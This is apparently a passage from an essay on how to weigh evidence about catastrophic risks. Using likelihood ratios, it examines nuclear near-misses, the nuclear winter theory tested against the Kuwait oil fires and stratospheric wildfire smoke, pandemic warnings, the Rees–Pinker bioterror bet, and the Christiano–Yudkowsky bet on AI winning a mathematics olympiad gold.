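Other philosophers reject the inference. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees that we could never find in our own past a catastrophe that killed everyone, but denies that this biases risk estimates the way survivorship bias would. *Against Anthropic Shadow* had also argued against correcting for the effect, though its author was extremely uncertain.

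Suppose there are also 1,000 safe planets, where the same catastrophe has only a 1% chance of happening. You live on a planet with a peaceful history, but you don't know which group it belongs to. About 990 safe planets and 500 dangerous ones have peaceful histories, so the odds are about 2 to 1 that yours is safe. The ordinary likelihood ratio, 99% divided by 50%, gives the same answer without any correction for the dead planets. The shadow appears only if you treat your survival as given and ask how common peaceful histories are among survivors. In the safe group, 99.9% of surviving planets have peaceful histories, compared with 91% in the dangerous group, so a peaceful history is then very weak evidence that your planet is safe.

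Much of the dispute is therefore about whether people may count their own survival as evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all fifty marksmen miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Most people find this convincing, and it suggests that survival should count as evidence.

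Whether we treat our survival as given matters less for nuclear war than for extinction, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. Suppose the chance of that is 90%. If we treat our survival as given, the 81 years without nuclear war favor a yearly risk of 0.1% over 1% by a ratio of 1.98, compared with 2.08 if we don't. If only one war in ten left survivors, the first ratio would fall to 1.12, and those 81 years would provide almost no evidence about the yearly risk.

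### Luck or working safeguards

Near-misses might be better evidence of the danger than a count of years without nuclear war. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

Pessimists believe Petrov's judgment saved the world at a very tense time. The United States was about to deploy missiles in Europe that could hit the western Soviet Union in as little as eight minutes. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* describes this as too little time for Soviet leaders to react. Optimists reply that it was Petrov's job to judge such warnings, that ground radar would have shown no missiles, and that his superiors would still have had to order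 an attack. Both sides agree about what Petrov did but disagree about what would have happened if he had acted differently.

The risk from near-misses depends on how many there are and how likely each is to lead to war. Suppose there have been ten. If each had a 5% chance of leading to war, the chance of getting through all ten was 60%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it was 99%. Peace is 1.7 times as likely in the second case, so it provides less than one bit of evidence, as before. Discovering an eleventh near-miss would count against the optimists because it would show that dangerous situations are more common than we thought, but it would also add another case in which something stopped a war.

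A better way to learn from an incident is to count the safeguards that were left. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Parker Jones, a weapons safety engineer, later wrote that three of the four safety mechanisms on one of them had failed. The last one held, but three failures out of four are a bad result for a system designed to rely on several layers. Counting these failures is much like counting reactor faults, which Ord and colleagues recommended. The failures are evidence about the risk of an accidental explosion, but they provide little evidence about whether leaders would start a war after a false alarm.

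The list of near-misses is also incomplete, partly because governments keep such incidents secret for decades. According to The National Interest's *In 1983, Russia and America Came to the Brink*, American intelligence at first did not take the Soviet fear of an attack in 1983 seriously enough, and the president received assessments that understated the danger. People who already believe the world has been lucky are also more likely to count a doubtful incident as a near-miss.

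### Warnings with dates and estimates with numbers

In December 1960 the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told an audience of American scientists that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years at most unless countries restricted nuclear weapons. He called this a certainty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned most nuclear tests in 1963, but arsenals kept growing through the decade, and no bomb went off in war or by accident.

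If Snow's certainty meant 99%, a decade without an explosion had a 1% chance on his view and a 90% chance on a view that put the risk at 1% a year, so the outcome favors the lower estimate by 90 to 1. This is very strong evidence against Snow's forecast, but almost none against people who think that a nuclear war is likely within a century. In 2004 the political scientist Graham Allison gave a more careful warning, that a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States in the next decade was more likely than not. No such attack happened, but this is only about one bit of evidence against him, because he had left almost a 50% chance of being wrong.

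Recent estimates are lower. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 domain experts and 41 superforecasters (generalists with top records on short-range questions) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster said 1%.

These figures correspond to yearly risks of about 0.25% and 0.05%. The chance of going 81 years without such a catastrophe would be 82% at the experts' rate and 96% at the superforecasters' rate, so the past hardly favors either group. Waiting until 2045 won't help much. If no catastrophe happens by then, the added evidence will favor the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.04 to 1. A catastrophe would favor the experts by 5 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to be useful.

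Forecasters with good records on ordinary questions can also disagree far more than this about nuclear risk. In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in the next month from a Russian nuclear weapon over London. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that the highest estimate was 0.02% and the lowest 0.000000005%, a factor of four million apart. All eight had considered it almost certain that no attack would happen that month, and none did, so the outcome could not show who was right.

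### The theory of nuclear winter

What a nuclear war would do to the climate is a different question, and scientists have been able to test parts of the answer. The theory grew out of research on Mars, where the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues had calculated how much a dust storm should cool the surface. They then calculated how much large volcanic eruptions should cool the Earth, usually a fraction of a degree, and Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear Winter*, reports that the results agreed well with actual measurements. Richard Turco, an expert on the effects of nuclear weapons, joined them in applying the same methods to a nuclear war. Their argument had several links:

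- Nuclear explosions set fire to cities, fuel stores and forests.
- The fires produce huge amounts of black soot, and rain removes only a small part of it.
- Hot air above the fires carries the soot high into the atmosphere.
- Sunlight warms the soot and the air around it, so it rises further, into the stratosphere. This is called self-lofting.
- The stratosphere is above the rain clouds, so the soot stays there for months or years and spreads around the world.
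- The soot blocks sunlight, the land cools, and harvests fail.

Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983) calculated in *Nuclear winter* that, in many wars with explosions totaling several thousand megatons, daylight could fall to a few percent of normal and temperatures on land to between −15°C and −25°C. Volcanic eruptions had provided a test of only the cooling, and they produce dust and droplets, which are much paler than soot. Sagan (1983) nevertheless argued in a second essay that countries should cut their strategic arsenals to a small percentage of their size, so that no war could cause such a catastrophe.

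### Sagan's forecast for Kuwait

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and threatened to set fire to Kuwait's oil wells. On January 22, 1991, after the first wells had begun to burn, Sagan appeared on the television program *Nightline*. As Discover (1992) recounts, he said the effects would be very similar to those of Tambora, an Indonesian volcano whose 1815 eruption led to "the year without a summer". He thought failed harvests were likely in South Asia and possible in much of the Northern Hemisphere.

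Eight days later, the Los Angeles Times article *A Weapon Beyond Control* (1991) said that the smoke might cover all of South Asia and perhaps 20% to 40% of the Northern Hemisphere, and that a single night of frost could destroy the Asian rice crop. It described the calculation as uncertain, but the danger to hundreds of millions of people as likely enough to change war plans. It didn't claim that the smoke would rise as high as Tambora's. Turco's calculations had put the smoke just below the stratosphere, where rain would eventually remove it, but the fires, which might burn for years, would keep replacing it.

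Other scientists were less worried. *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted* reported that the British Meteorological Office and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expected little effect on global temperatures but possibly strong cooling nearby. Richard Small, an atmospheric scientist in California, predicted that most of the smoke would rise only about two miles. Larry Flak, a drilling engineer quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Nuclear Winter’ Fears Unfounded*, said that at worst one to two million barrels of oil a day would burn. The fires burned about 4.6 million barrels a day, so Flak was right to dismiss a global disaster, but partly because he greatly underestimated the fires.

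### What the aircraft measured

Hobbs and Radke's *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* reports measurements from two research aircraft that flew through the smoke in May and June 1991. The smoke was not as black as scientists had expected, partly because the oil burned quite efficiently and some of the wells gave off white, salty smoke. Over parts of the Gulf it was still thick enough to absorb 75% to 80% of the sunlight, and Bahrain, about 400 kilometers away, had its coldest May in 35 years. But the effects beyond the Gulf region were small, and neither the monsoon nor Asia's harvest failed.

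The forecast was wrong in several ways. The fires gave off about 3,400 metric tons of soot a day, a twentieth of what some worst-case predictions had assumed. The smoke particles attracted water, so clouds and rain removed them within days. Sunlight did heat the smoke, and it rose a little, but the aircraft never found any above 6 kilometers, well below the stratosphere, which begins at about 13 kilometers there.

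Hobbs and Radke also applied these results to nuclear winter. The theory's latest calculations assumed that burning petroleum turns 3% to 10% of its mass into soot, with an average of 6%. In the combined smoke from the Kuwaiti wells, the figure was only 0.3% to 0.6%. However, burning pools of oil are a better model for a nuclear war than burning wells, and two pools in Kuwait produced 1.6% and 2.8%. Petroleum accounts for about a third of the soot in the theory, so replacing the assumed 6% with the average of the two pools would cut the total by roughly a fifth. That is a substantial reduction, but it doesn't refute the theory. The combined smoke was paler than expected for an oil fire, but still slightly darker than the theory's calculations assume for burning cities.

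### How critics used the miss

Newspapers treated the fires as a test that Sagan had failed. *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992) called them one of the biggest atmospheric experiments ever conducted and said that Sagan had expected them to demonstrate nuclear winter. Fred Singer, a physicist who had debated Sagan on *Nightline*, later recalled in a piece for the Independent Institute that the smoke had rained out after a few days, and he dismissed the whole theory as "politics disguised as science".

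Turco told *Discover* that comparisons with nuclear winter were irrelevant, because the Kuwait oil fires produced less than 1% of the smoke that a full-scale nuclear war would. According to a Navy document released by the US Department of Defense (1996), even a massive oil fire lacks the energy to push smoke into the stratosphere. If so, the smoke over Kuwait would probably have stayed low whether or not the nuclear winter theory was true, so its staying low is very weak evidence about burning cities.

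But Turco's defense can't excuse everything. He and Sagan made the forecast with the methods of the nuclear winter theory, and if the Asian harvest had failed, they could fairly have claimed support for those methods. The harvest's success should therefore count against those methods to some extent. It is a good reason to distrust Sagan and Turco's estimates of soot and rain, and a better one to distrust their confidence. Sagan accepted much of this. In a list of his own mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World*, he wrote that Asia had been spared and that he had not sufficiently stressed the uncertainty of the calculations. But he did not give up the theory. In *Nuclear winter in the post-Cold War era*, Sagan and Turco (1993) still argued that the remaining arsenals were dangerous enough to require massive reductions.

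### Smoke that did reach the stratosphere

On August 12, 2017, wildfires in western Canada created a huge thundercloud that carried smoke up to about 12 kilometers. For *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere* (2019), Yu, Toon and colleagues tracked the smoke by satellite. It rose to 23 kilometers within two months and remained detectable for more than eight months. In their computer model, smoke with 2% black carbon, the dark part of soot, rose at about the observed rate. Without heating from sunlight, too little of the simulated smoke moved toward the tropics. Brian Toon, one of the scientists behind the 1983 nuclear winter theory, said in *Analysis of wildfire smoke will help calibrate climate models* (2019) that he and his colleagues had predicted such a rise in the 1980s but nobody had observed it before.

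The fire had injected only about 6,000 metric tons of black carbon, an amount the Kuwaiti fires produced in less than two days. The important difference was the smoke's starting height. Over Kuwait it stayed low enough for rain to remove it, while in Canada the thundercloud had already lifted it to the edge of the stratosphere, where self-lofting could carry it higher.

Observations of the 2017 smoke also corrected the theory. The smoke lasted about 150 days, 40% less than a standard model predicted, probably because chemical reactions destroyed much of it. Toon said that the cooling after a nuclear war might therefore be somewhat shorter than models had predicted. But Yu and colleagues found that the paler organic part of the smoke lasted for months, while most studies of nuclear winter had assumed it would disappear quickly enough to ignore.

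In a second case, smoke from the Australian wildfires of 2019–20 rose from 14 to 30 kilometers between January and March 2020, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025).

| Event | Link it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanic eruptions | Cooling by particles in the stratosphere | Close to the calculations |
| Kuwait oil fires, 1991 | Soot production, removal by rain, rise from the ground | Less soot, faster removal and a lower rise than Sagan and Turco expected |
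| Canadian wildfires, 2017 | Self-lofting and time in the stratosphere | Rise as predicted, but a shorter stay |
| Australian wildfires, 2019–20 | Self-lofting | Rise from 14 to 30 km |

None of these events tested whether a burning city would send large amounts of soot high enough for self-lofting to matter. The best evidence is from the Second World War. The firestorm in Hamburg in 1943 sent smoke to an estimated 9 to 12 kilometers, about where the stratosphere begins at that latitude. Hiroshima also had a firestorm, but estimates of its smoke height are uncertain, and the fire in Nagasaki covered only a quarter of the area that Hiroshima's did. The National Academies warn that old urban fires may be a poor guide to modern ones, because building materials and city layouts have changed.

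Scientists still disagree about this link. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) finds that most studies predict substantial global cooling if a lot of soot gets high enough, but that their results conflict on whether it would. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe effects, while those at the US nuclear weapons laboratories mostly don't. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has influenced their conclusions, but adds that the researchers who first warned of nuclear winter were not politically neutral either.

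The effects also depend on the size of the war, which researchers can't predict by studying fires. The National Academies criticize some earlier studies for assuming that a country would use its entire arsenal, when about half is more likely. They also point out that uncertainty accumulates between the first explosions and the resulting crop failures. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war, but its members will have the same few burned cities to learn from.

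## Pandemic warnings before and during COVID-19

Nobody has fought a nuclear war since 1945, but new diseases appear every few years, and epidemiologists have data from the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968. Most outbreaks die out after killing few people. The worst pandemics are too rare to provide a useful sample, and none is known to have begun with a deliberate release. Health officials therefore often warn of a disaster that seldom follows, and the public remembers the warnings that came to nothing.

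### Two false alarms

In early 1976 a swine influenza virus infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. It resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. President Gerald Ford's advisers said a pandemic was possible but didn't agree on a probability, and in March he announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Vaccination began in October, but no pandemic came. The government stopped the campaign in December, after about 45 million Americans had been vaccinated, because the vaccine was causing Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can lead to paralysis, in about one person per 100,000.

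Ford's decision in March is easier to defend than the decision to go ahead in October. A repeat of 1918 could have killed a million Americans, so even a 10% chance of one justified an expensive precaution. But the virus did not reappear during the southern hemisphere's winter, when influenza usually spreads there. If a pandemic virus had an 80% chance of reappearing by then, its absence should have lowered a 10% risk to about 2%. Some scientists had proposed making the vaccine and storing it unless the virus reappeared. That would have protected the country almost as well, and harmed nobody if the virus did not return.

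In June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of another swine influenza. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but researchers later estimated that between 150,000 and 575,000 people had died. That toll was similar to an ordinary influenza season's, though more of the dead were young. Members of the Council of Europe's assembly accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger, and journalists found that some of its advisers had worked for vaccine makers. A review committee found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions. It also warned that the world was badly prepared for a severe pandemic.

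The WHO was right about the spread of the virus, which reached most of the world. Its alert scale measured how far a virus had spread, not how deadly it was, but many people understood "pandemic" to mean mass death. A warning can damage its author's credibility even when it is literally correct, if the author doesn't specify what would count as a failure.

France ordered 94 million doses of swine flu vaccine in 2009 and used about 6 million, and critics mocked its health minister for overspending. Over the next decade, the state's stock of surgical masks shrank from about a billion to just over 100 million, and hospitals ran short when COVID-19 arrived. The memory of 2009 was probably one reason the stock shrank, along with tighter budgets and a decision to leave more of the stockpiling to employers.

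### When nothing follows a 10% warning

Suppose an expert gives each serious new outbreak a 10% chance of becoming a pandemic that kills millions, while a skeptic says 1%. The expert therefore gives the next outbreak a 90% chance of fading before then, and the skeptic 99%. If it fades, the likelihood ratio is only 1.1 in the skeptic's favor. A reader who started with even odds should then give the expert a 48% chance of having the better estimate, and 45% after a second outbreak fades.

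A reader would need to see about 23 such outbreaks in a row to be 90% confident in the skeptic, which would take most of a century at one serious alarm every four years. But a single pandemic would favor the expert by 10 to 1, enough to cancel about 24 false alarms. If the expert had put the chance of a pandemic at 90% instead of 10%, one outbreak that didn't become a pandemic would have favored the skeptic by almost 10 to 1.

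One or two false alarms can refute a confident warning but not one that gives a low probability. This gives people who issue warnings a reason to keep their probabilities low or leave them out, as Ford's advisers did. Researchers can partly get around this by pooling warnings from many experts and diseases and checking whether about a tenth of the 10% warnings came true. That would test how well the experts judge outbreaks in general, but it would be a weak test of their judgment about the very worst ones, because few of the outbreaks would be anything like the 1918 flu.

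Officials also have to act before such a record exists. At a 10% risk, a precaution is worth taking if its expense and harms total less than a tenth of the loss it would prevent, and nine times out of ten it will prove unnecessary. Officials should count lost trust among the harms, since people who remember an unnecessary vaccine may refuse the next one.

### The bet between Rees and Pinker

The British astronomer Martin Rees made a dated pandemic forecast on Long Bets, a website for public wagers. He predicted that one case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. Bioerror meant an accident with effects like those of an attack. Casualties could include people who needed hospital treatment, but not indirect deaths. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017 for $400, with the winnings going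 to charity. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, an article the two men wrote together, Rees (2021) recalls that he fervently hoped to lose, so his willingness to bet is poor evidence of how likely he thought the disaster was.

Rees argued that biotechnology, unlike nuclear weapons, needs only small, ordinary equipment, and that thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a catastrophe by 2020. Pinker replied that any extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened is unlikely. The worst cases he could find were a cult's nonfatal poisoning of 751 people, the anthrax letters that killed five, and a leak of Soviet anthrax that killed 66. He added that few people want senseless destruction and fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a dangerous virus. He also thought that pessimists have an unfair advantage in public debate because they seem responsible,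 while optimists seem complacent.

COVID-19 then killed far more people than the bet required. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, counts at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. But Rees had excluded natural pandemics from the bet, and Pinker would not have accepted it otherwise. They agreed that Rees would win if the virus had come from a laboratory and Pinker would win if people had caught it from an animal.

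In January 2021 most experts favored an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner. But Pinker and Rees both thought a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology was still possible, so they postponed settling the bet. They later adopted a criterion and deadline from the forecasting site Metaculus (Pinker, 2024, *Betting men*). Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two public health agencies from a list of 11 had said that COVID-19 more likely than not began in a laboratory. The median forecast from 579 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* was 2%. Ridley found that most of the listed agencies had expressed no view and that one, Public Health England, no longer existed.

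The deadline passed without two such statements, so Pinker won under the agreed rule. Shortly before, he had told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 60%, which implies he thought Rees was probably right about the facts. The low figure on Metaculus was likewise a good forecast of what health agencies would say, not an estimate of where the virus came from.

Whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak is still an open scientific question. Ridley thinks a leak is likely because, the year before the outbreak, scientists in Wuhan were party to a plan to insert a particular genetic sequence into this family of bat viruses. A virus of that family with such a sequence then appeared in the same city, and nobody has found the animals that would have carried it there. But most of the early cases that doctors identified had links to a market that sold live animals. In an anonymous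 survey of experts by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, about a fifth thought an accident was the more likely origin.

Later statements have not brought agreement about the virus's origin. The CIA concluded in January 2025 that a laboratory origin was more likely, but Fortune (2025) reported that it had low confidence in this and no new intelligence. That June, an advisory group to WHO (2025) reported that it still lacked much of the information it needed, and WHO's director-general said that every hypothesis had to remain under consideration. Twenty-three of the group's 27 original members wrote in a *Nature* comment, excerpted in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) described work at the Wuhan institute as "widely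 viewed" as the source of a leak, but American intelligence agencies remained divided, according to The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments*.

The lesson of the bet depends heavily on the origin of COVID-19. Suppose Rees's view of biotechnology implied a 20% chance of the kind of disaster they bet on by the end of 2020, and Pinker's view implied 2%. Proof of a leak would favor Rees's view by 10 to 1, so a reader who began by thinking the two views equally likely should raise the probability of Rees's view from 50% to 91%. Proof of an animal origin would lower it only to 45%, because Rees's view also made a disaster by 2020 unlikely. The same reader should settle on about 73% if they think a leak is 60% likely, and about 54% if they think it is 20% likely. The silence of the health agencies should hardly change these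 figures, since most would have kept silent in either case.

Part of the disagreement between Rees and Pinker can be checked without knowing where COVID-19 came from. Rees's argument depends on dangerous viruses becoming easier to make. In 2018 a team in Edmonton reported that it had synthesized horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, which implied that someone could construct smallpox too. This supports Rees's claim about capability. It doesn't weaken Pinker's argument that hardly anybody with the ability would want to use it, though that argument doesn't apply to accidents.

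### Ioannidis and the missing data

On March 17, 2020, John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist known for his criticism of unreliable medical research, argued in *A fiasco in the making* that governments were taking drastic measures without knowing how many people had the virus. Doctors were mostly testing people who were already very ill, which made the disease look deadlier than it was. His best evidence came from the *Diamond Princess*, a quarantined cruise ship where about 1% of the infected passengers and crew had died. Most of the passengers were elderly, so he expected a lower death rate in the general population, probably between 0.05% and 1%.

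Ioannidis then calculated that if the virus infected 1% of Americans and killed 0.3% of those it infected, about 10,000 would die, too few to stand out among the usual deaths from influenza-like illness. He also gave a pessimistic scenario, which he did not endorse, with 40 million deaths worldwide. He also feared the response, and in the closing passage, which MedicalBrief reprinted, he warned that after months or years of lockdown, "billions, not just millions, of lives may be eventually at stake".

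American deaths passed 10,000 within three weeks and eventually exceeded 1.1 million. The Express Tribune's *WHO says all Covid origin theories still open* cites a WHO estimate of 20 million deaths worldwide. Ioannidis could say that the 10,000 was only an illustration. It was too low mainly because the virus infected far more than the 1% of the population he had assumed, but readers in March needed to know how likely that assumption was. His fatality rate of 0.3% was probably too low as well, at least before vaccines, because about 0.3% of the whole American population died. He was right to ask for tests on random samples of the population, which governments could have carried out while restrictions were in force.

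In June 2020 Ioannidis and two statisticians, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner, argued that forecasting for COVID-19 had failed. One of their examples was a Massachusetts General Hospital model that projected more than 23,000 deaths within a month if the state of Georgia reopened. The actual number was 896. The causes they listed included poor data, wrong assumptions and models whose results changed greatly with small changes in inputs.

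Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, replied with two co-authors in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020). They accepted that the forecasts had missed but thought that both the forecasters and their critics were making a mistake, because a single number for the deaths in a pandemic describes the danger poorly even if it turns out to be correct. In January 2020, when fewer than 100 people were known to have died, Taleb and Bar-Yam had helped write a note calling for early restrictions on movement. The note relied on how contagious diseases behave in general and gave no forecast of deaths.

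### Why the average of past epidemics misleads

Their argument depends on fat tails, which also drive Weitzman's dismal theorem about climate change. Imagine a world in which each step up in the size of an epidemic makes it ten times as deadly but only about five times as rare:

| Deaths in the epidemic | Share of epidemics | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% | 800 |
| 10,000 | 16% | 1,600 |
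| 100,000 | 3.2% | 3,200 |
| 1 million | 0.64% | 6,400 |
| 10 million | 0.128% | 12,800 |
| 100 million | 0.032% | 32,000 |

The true average is 56,800 deaths per epidemic, and more than half of it comes from a kind of epidemic that makes up about 1 in 3,000. Suppose historians have records of ten epidemics. Typically, eight would have killed 1,000 people each and two would have killed 10,000 each, for an average of 2,800. There is a 66% chance that none of the ten killed more than 10,000. If an eleventh then kills 10 million, the average jumps to more than 900,000, going from about 20 times too low to about 16 times too high.

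The average also depends heavily on the largest epidemic in the table. Adding one more step, to a billion deaths, would double the average to 114,400, even though only about one epidemic in 15,600 would be that large. With no upper limit, the average would be infinite.

Statisticians describe a fat tail by its index, α. The chance of an epidemic larger than x falls in proportion to x^−α, so a smaller α means a fatter tail. In the example α is about 0.7, and a distribution with an α of 1 or less has no finite average for the records to approach. Cirillo and Taleb studied 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people and estimated an α below 1. The world's population limits the number of deaths, so the real average is finite, but no reasonable number of past epidemics would be enough to estimate it. In a section of *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, Cirillo suggests treating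 anything with an α of 2.5 or less as unpredictable in practice.

Contagion helps explain the fat tail. If infections double every three days, they multiply by 1,024 in 30 days. If they double every two and a half days, they multiply by 4,096, and if every three and a half days, by 380. If those faster and slower rates are equally likely, the expected multiple is about 2,240, more than twice the figure for three days. Uncertainty about the growth rate therefore raises the expected number of deaths.

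Taleb and colleagues use the same point against a comparison by Ioannidis and others, who had estimated that in most of the badly hit places they studied, the daily risk for people under 65 was about the same as that of driving between 13 and 101 miles. But infections spread from person to person and car crashes do not, so a risk that is small for each person can still be enormous for a city.

### What forecasters can still get right

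Taleb and colleagues agree that people can forecast whether an event will pass some threshold, and that the Brier score suits such questions, but they object that the answer leaves out most of what a planner needs. In the example above, an epidemic has a 0.8% chance of killing at least a million people, but epidemics that do so kill 6.4 million on average. A forecaster could be perfectly calibrated on the threshold and have no idea of that average. They therefore dismiss forecasting tournaments as a way to assess extreme risks.

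This is a good objection to using threshold questions to plan hospital capacity. It applies less to human extinction, which does not vary in severity. For extinction, as for nuclear war, the difficulty is that forecasts of small probabilities take a long time to score.

Taleb and colleagues also point out that a forecast can change what happens. On June 30, 2020, Anthony Fauci, the leading US infectious disease official, warned that the country could reach 100,000 new infections a day. They wrote that nobody should judge this warning by its accuracy, because he was describing what could happen if people did nothing. Daily cases passed 100,000 by early November anyway. If they had not, it would have been hard to tell a successful warning from a false one. Forecasters can reduce this problem by saying in advance what they expect under each policy, as climate modelers do with emissions. The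 1976 swine flu warning cannot be defended this way, because the virus had disappeared months before anyone received the vaccine.

Their theory of the tail can be tested. They drew random groups of 30 from the 72 epidemics and found that the estimates of α stayed similar, so their result did not depend on a few cases. They add that one extreme event can refute a theory under which such events are practically impossible. If a pandemic that kills 20 million people has a one-in-a-million chance under a model, a single one should be enough to make people abandon the model.

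### How far precaution extends

Taleb and colleagues conclude that when survival is at stake, people should demand evidence that something is harmless before they accept it. They compare this to leaving a plane before takeoff if you doubt the pilot's skill. The rule would forbid almost everything if people applied it universally, since hardly anyone can prove that a new technology or an unfamiliar virus is harmless. Taleb and colleagues recognize the danger of frivolous claims and limit the rule to risks that multiply and can affect a whole system, such as contagious diseases.

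That limit excludes car crashes but not the false alarms. The Fort Dix and 2009 viruses were both contagious, so the rule would have called for early action against them. Ioannidis and his co-authors made the related objection that Cirillo and Taleb had selected extreme cases, since tens of millions of outbreaks must have ended after a couple of deaths. Taleb and colleagues answered that they had deliberately studied only epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths, and that extreme events are the right data for learning about extremes.

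Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. The 72 epidemics show how bad an outbreak may become once it has killed 1,000 people, but not how likely a new outbreak is to get that far. COVID-19 had passed 1,000 deaths well before Ioannidis published his article in March, so he had less reason to wait for better data than an official would have had in January. The 1976 outbreak killed only one person. An official who hears of a new virus needs an estimate of how often such outbreaks grow, which is an ordinary forecasting question with many past cases.

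Precautions can also carry fat-tailed risks. When Ioannidis warned that lockdowns might endanger billions of lives, he relied on an unproven worst case, much as his opponents did, and a strict demand for evidence of no harm would have ruled out lockdowns too. Taleb and colleagues could reply that economic losses do not spread like a virus, but they write that a slight fall in sales can set off interlocking collapses across industries, which seems to be a risk that multiplies.

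They therefore prefer modest, early measures, such as masks, quarantine for travelers and limits on gatherings where one person can infect many. They regard lockdowns as the result of failing to take such measures in time. A rough forecast is enough to justify a modest precaution, because the precaution is worth taking over a wide range of probabilities. Storing the vaccine in 1976 would have been such a precaution. Closing borders whenever a new virus appears might not be, if most of those viruses would have died out anyway.

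## The Christiano–Yudkowsky bet on the mathematics olympiad

Rees and Pinker bet on whether a disaster would happen. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagreed about the way dangerous AI would arrive, bet instead on a mathematics contest for high-school students. They had looked for a question more closely tied to the disaster but found no suitable one that they disagreed about and could settle in time.

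Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected AI's effects to build up gradually. He thought progress in a crowded field is usually continuous, and that companies would invest heavily in economically important uses of AI long before it became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky thought AI might jump abruptly to abilities far beyond ours. Researchers call such a jump a hard takeoff, and it would leave little chance to learn from weaker systems first. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, still gave a hard takeoff about a 30% chance.

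### Looking for something to bet on

Yudkowsky named several events that he considered more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. One was that the world economy would double within some four-year period before the world ended. This is close to the central dispute, because a gradual takeoff should produce several years of very fast economic growth before any such end. Christiano offered a milder version, a 25% chance of four consecutive years before 2045 with growth above 10% a year, which would make the economy at least 46% larger.

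But it was hard to say when Yudkowsky would win such a bet. Unless the world was about to end, he would have to wait until 2045. Christiano suggested paying him once it was clear that four years of fast growth could no longer happen, for example if the economy grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Christiano admitted that paying out only right before the end was unsatisfying. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could risk a surprising prediction, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days".

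In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) for their bet. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, each with three problems worth seven points apiece, and must write full proofs. Christiano had competed in 2008, and at first he thought an AI could not possibly win gold by 2025. After looking up old problems and medal thresholds, he raised his estimate to 8%. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky spent less time on his estimate and gave at least a 16% chance of gold.

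### One bit against an eighth

Christiano published the terms in February 2022, along with the credit each man would earn. They staked no money. Christiano treated Yudkowsky's "at least 16%" as exactly 16%.

| | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Likelihood ratio | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | 8% | 16% | 2 in Yudkowsky's favor | 1 bit |
| No AI wins gold | 92% | 84% | 1.095 in Christiano's favor | 0.13 bits |

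The credit is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn log₂(16/8) = 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would earn log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano encouraged Yudkowsky to state a higher probability, because then both could earn more. If Yudkowsky had said 40%, he could have earned 2.3 bits and Christiano 0.6.

The terms made this a weak test. If Yudkowsky's 16% was correct, he could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. At that rate, moving a reader from odds of 1 to 9 against him to odds of 9 to 1 in his favor would take nearly 130 such independent bets. Christiano wrote that he would have preferred a larger portfolio of bets.

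Christiano first suggested that if Yudkowsky won, someone who had trusted them both equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight, a change of one bit. One commenter thought this far too strong, since neither seemed to have put much effort into the question, and proposed multiplying Yudkowsky's weight by about 1.05, or 0.07 bits. Christiano largely agreed. He kept the one-bit score but moved the advice about trust to a footnote, explaining that comparing a few hours of thought by two people gives imperfect evidence about their models of AI.

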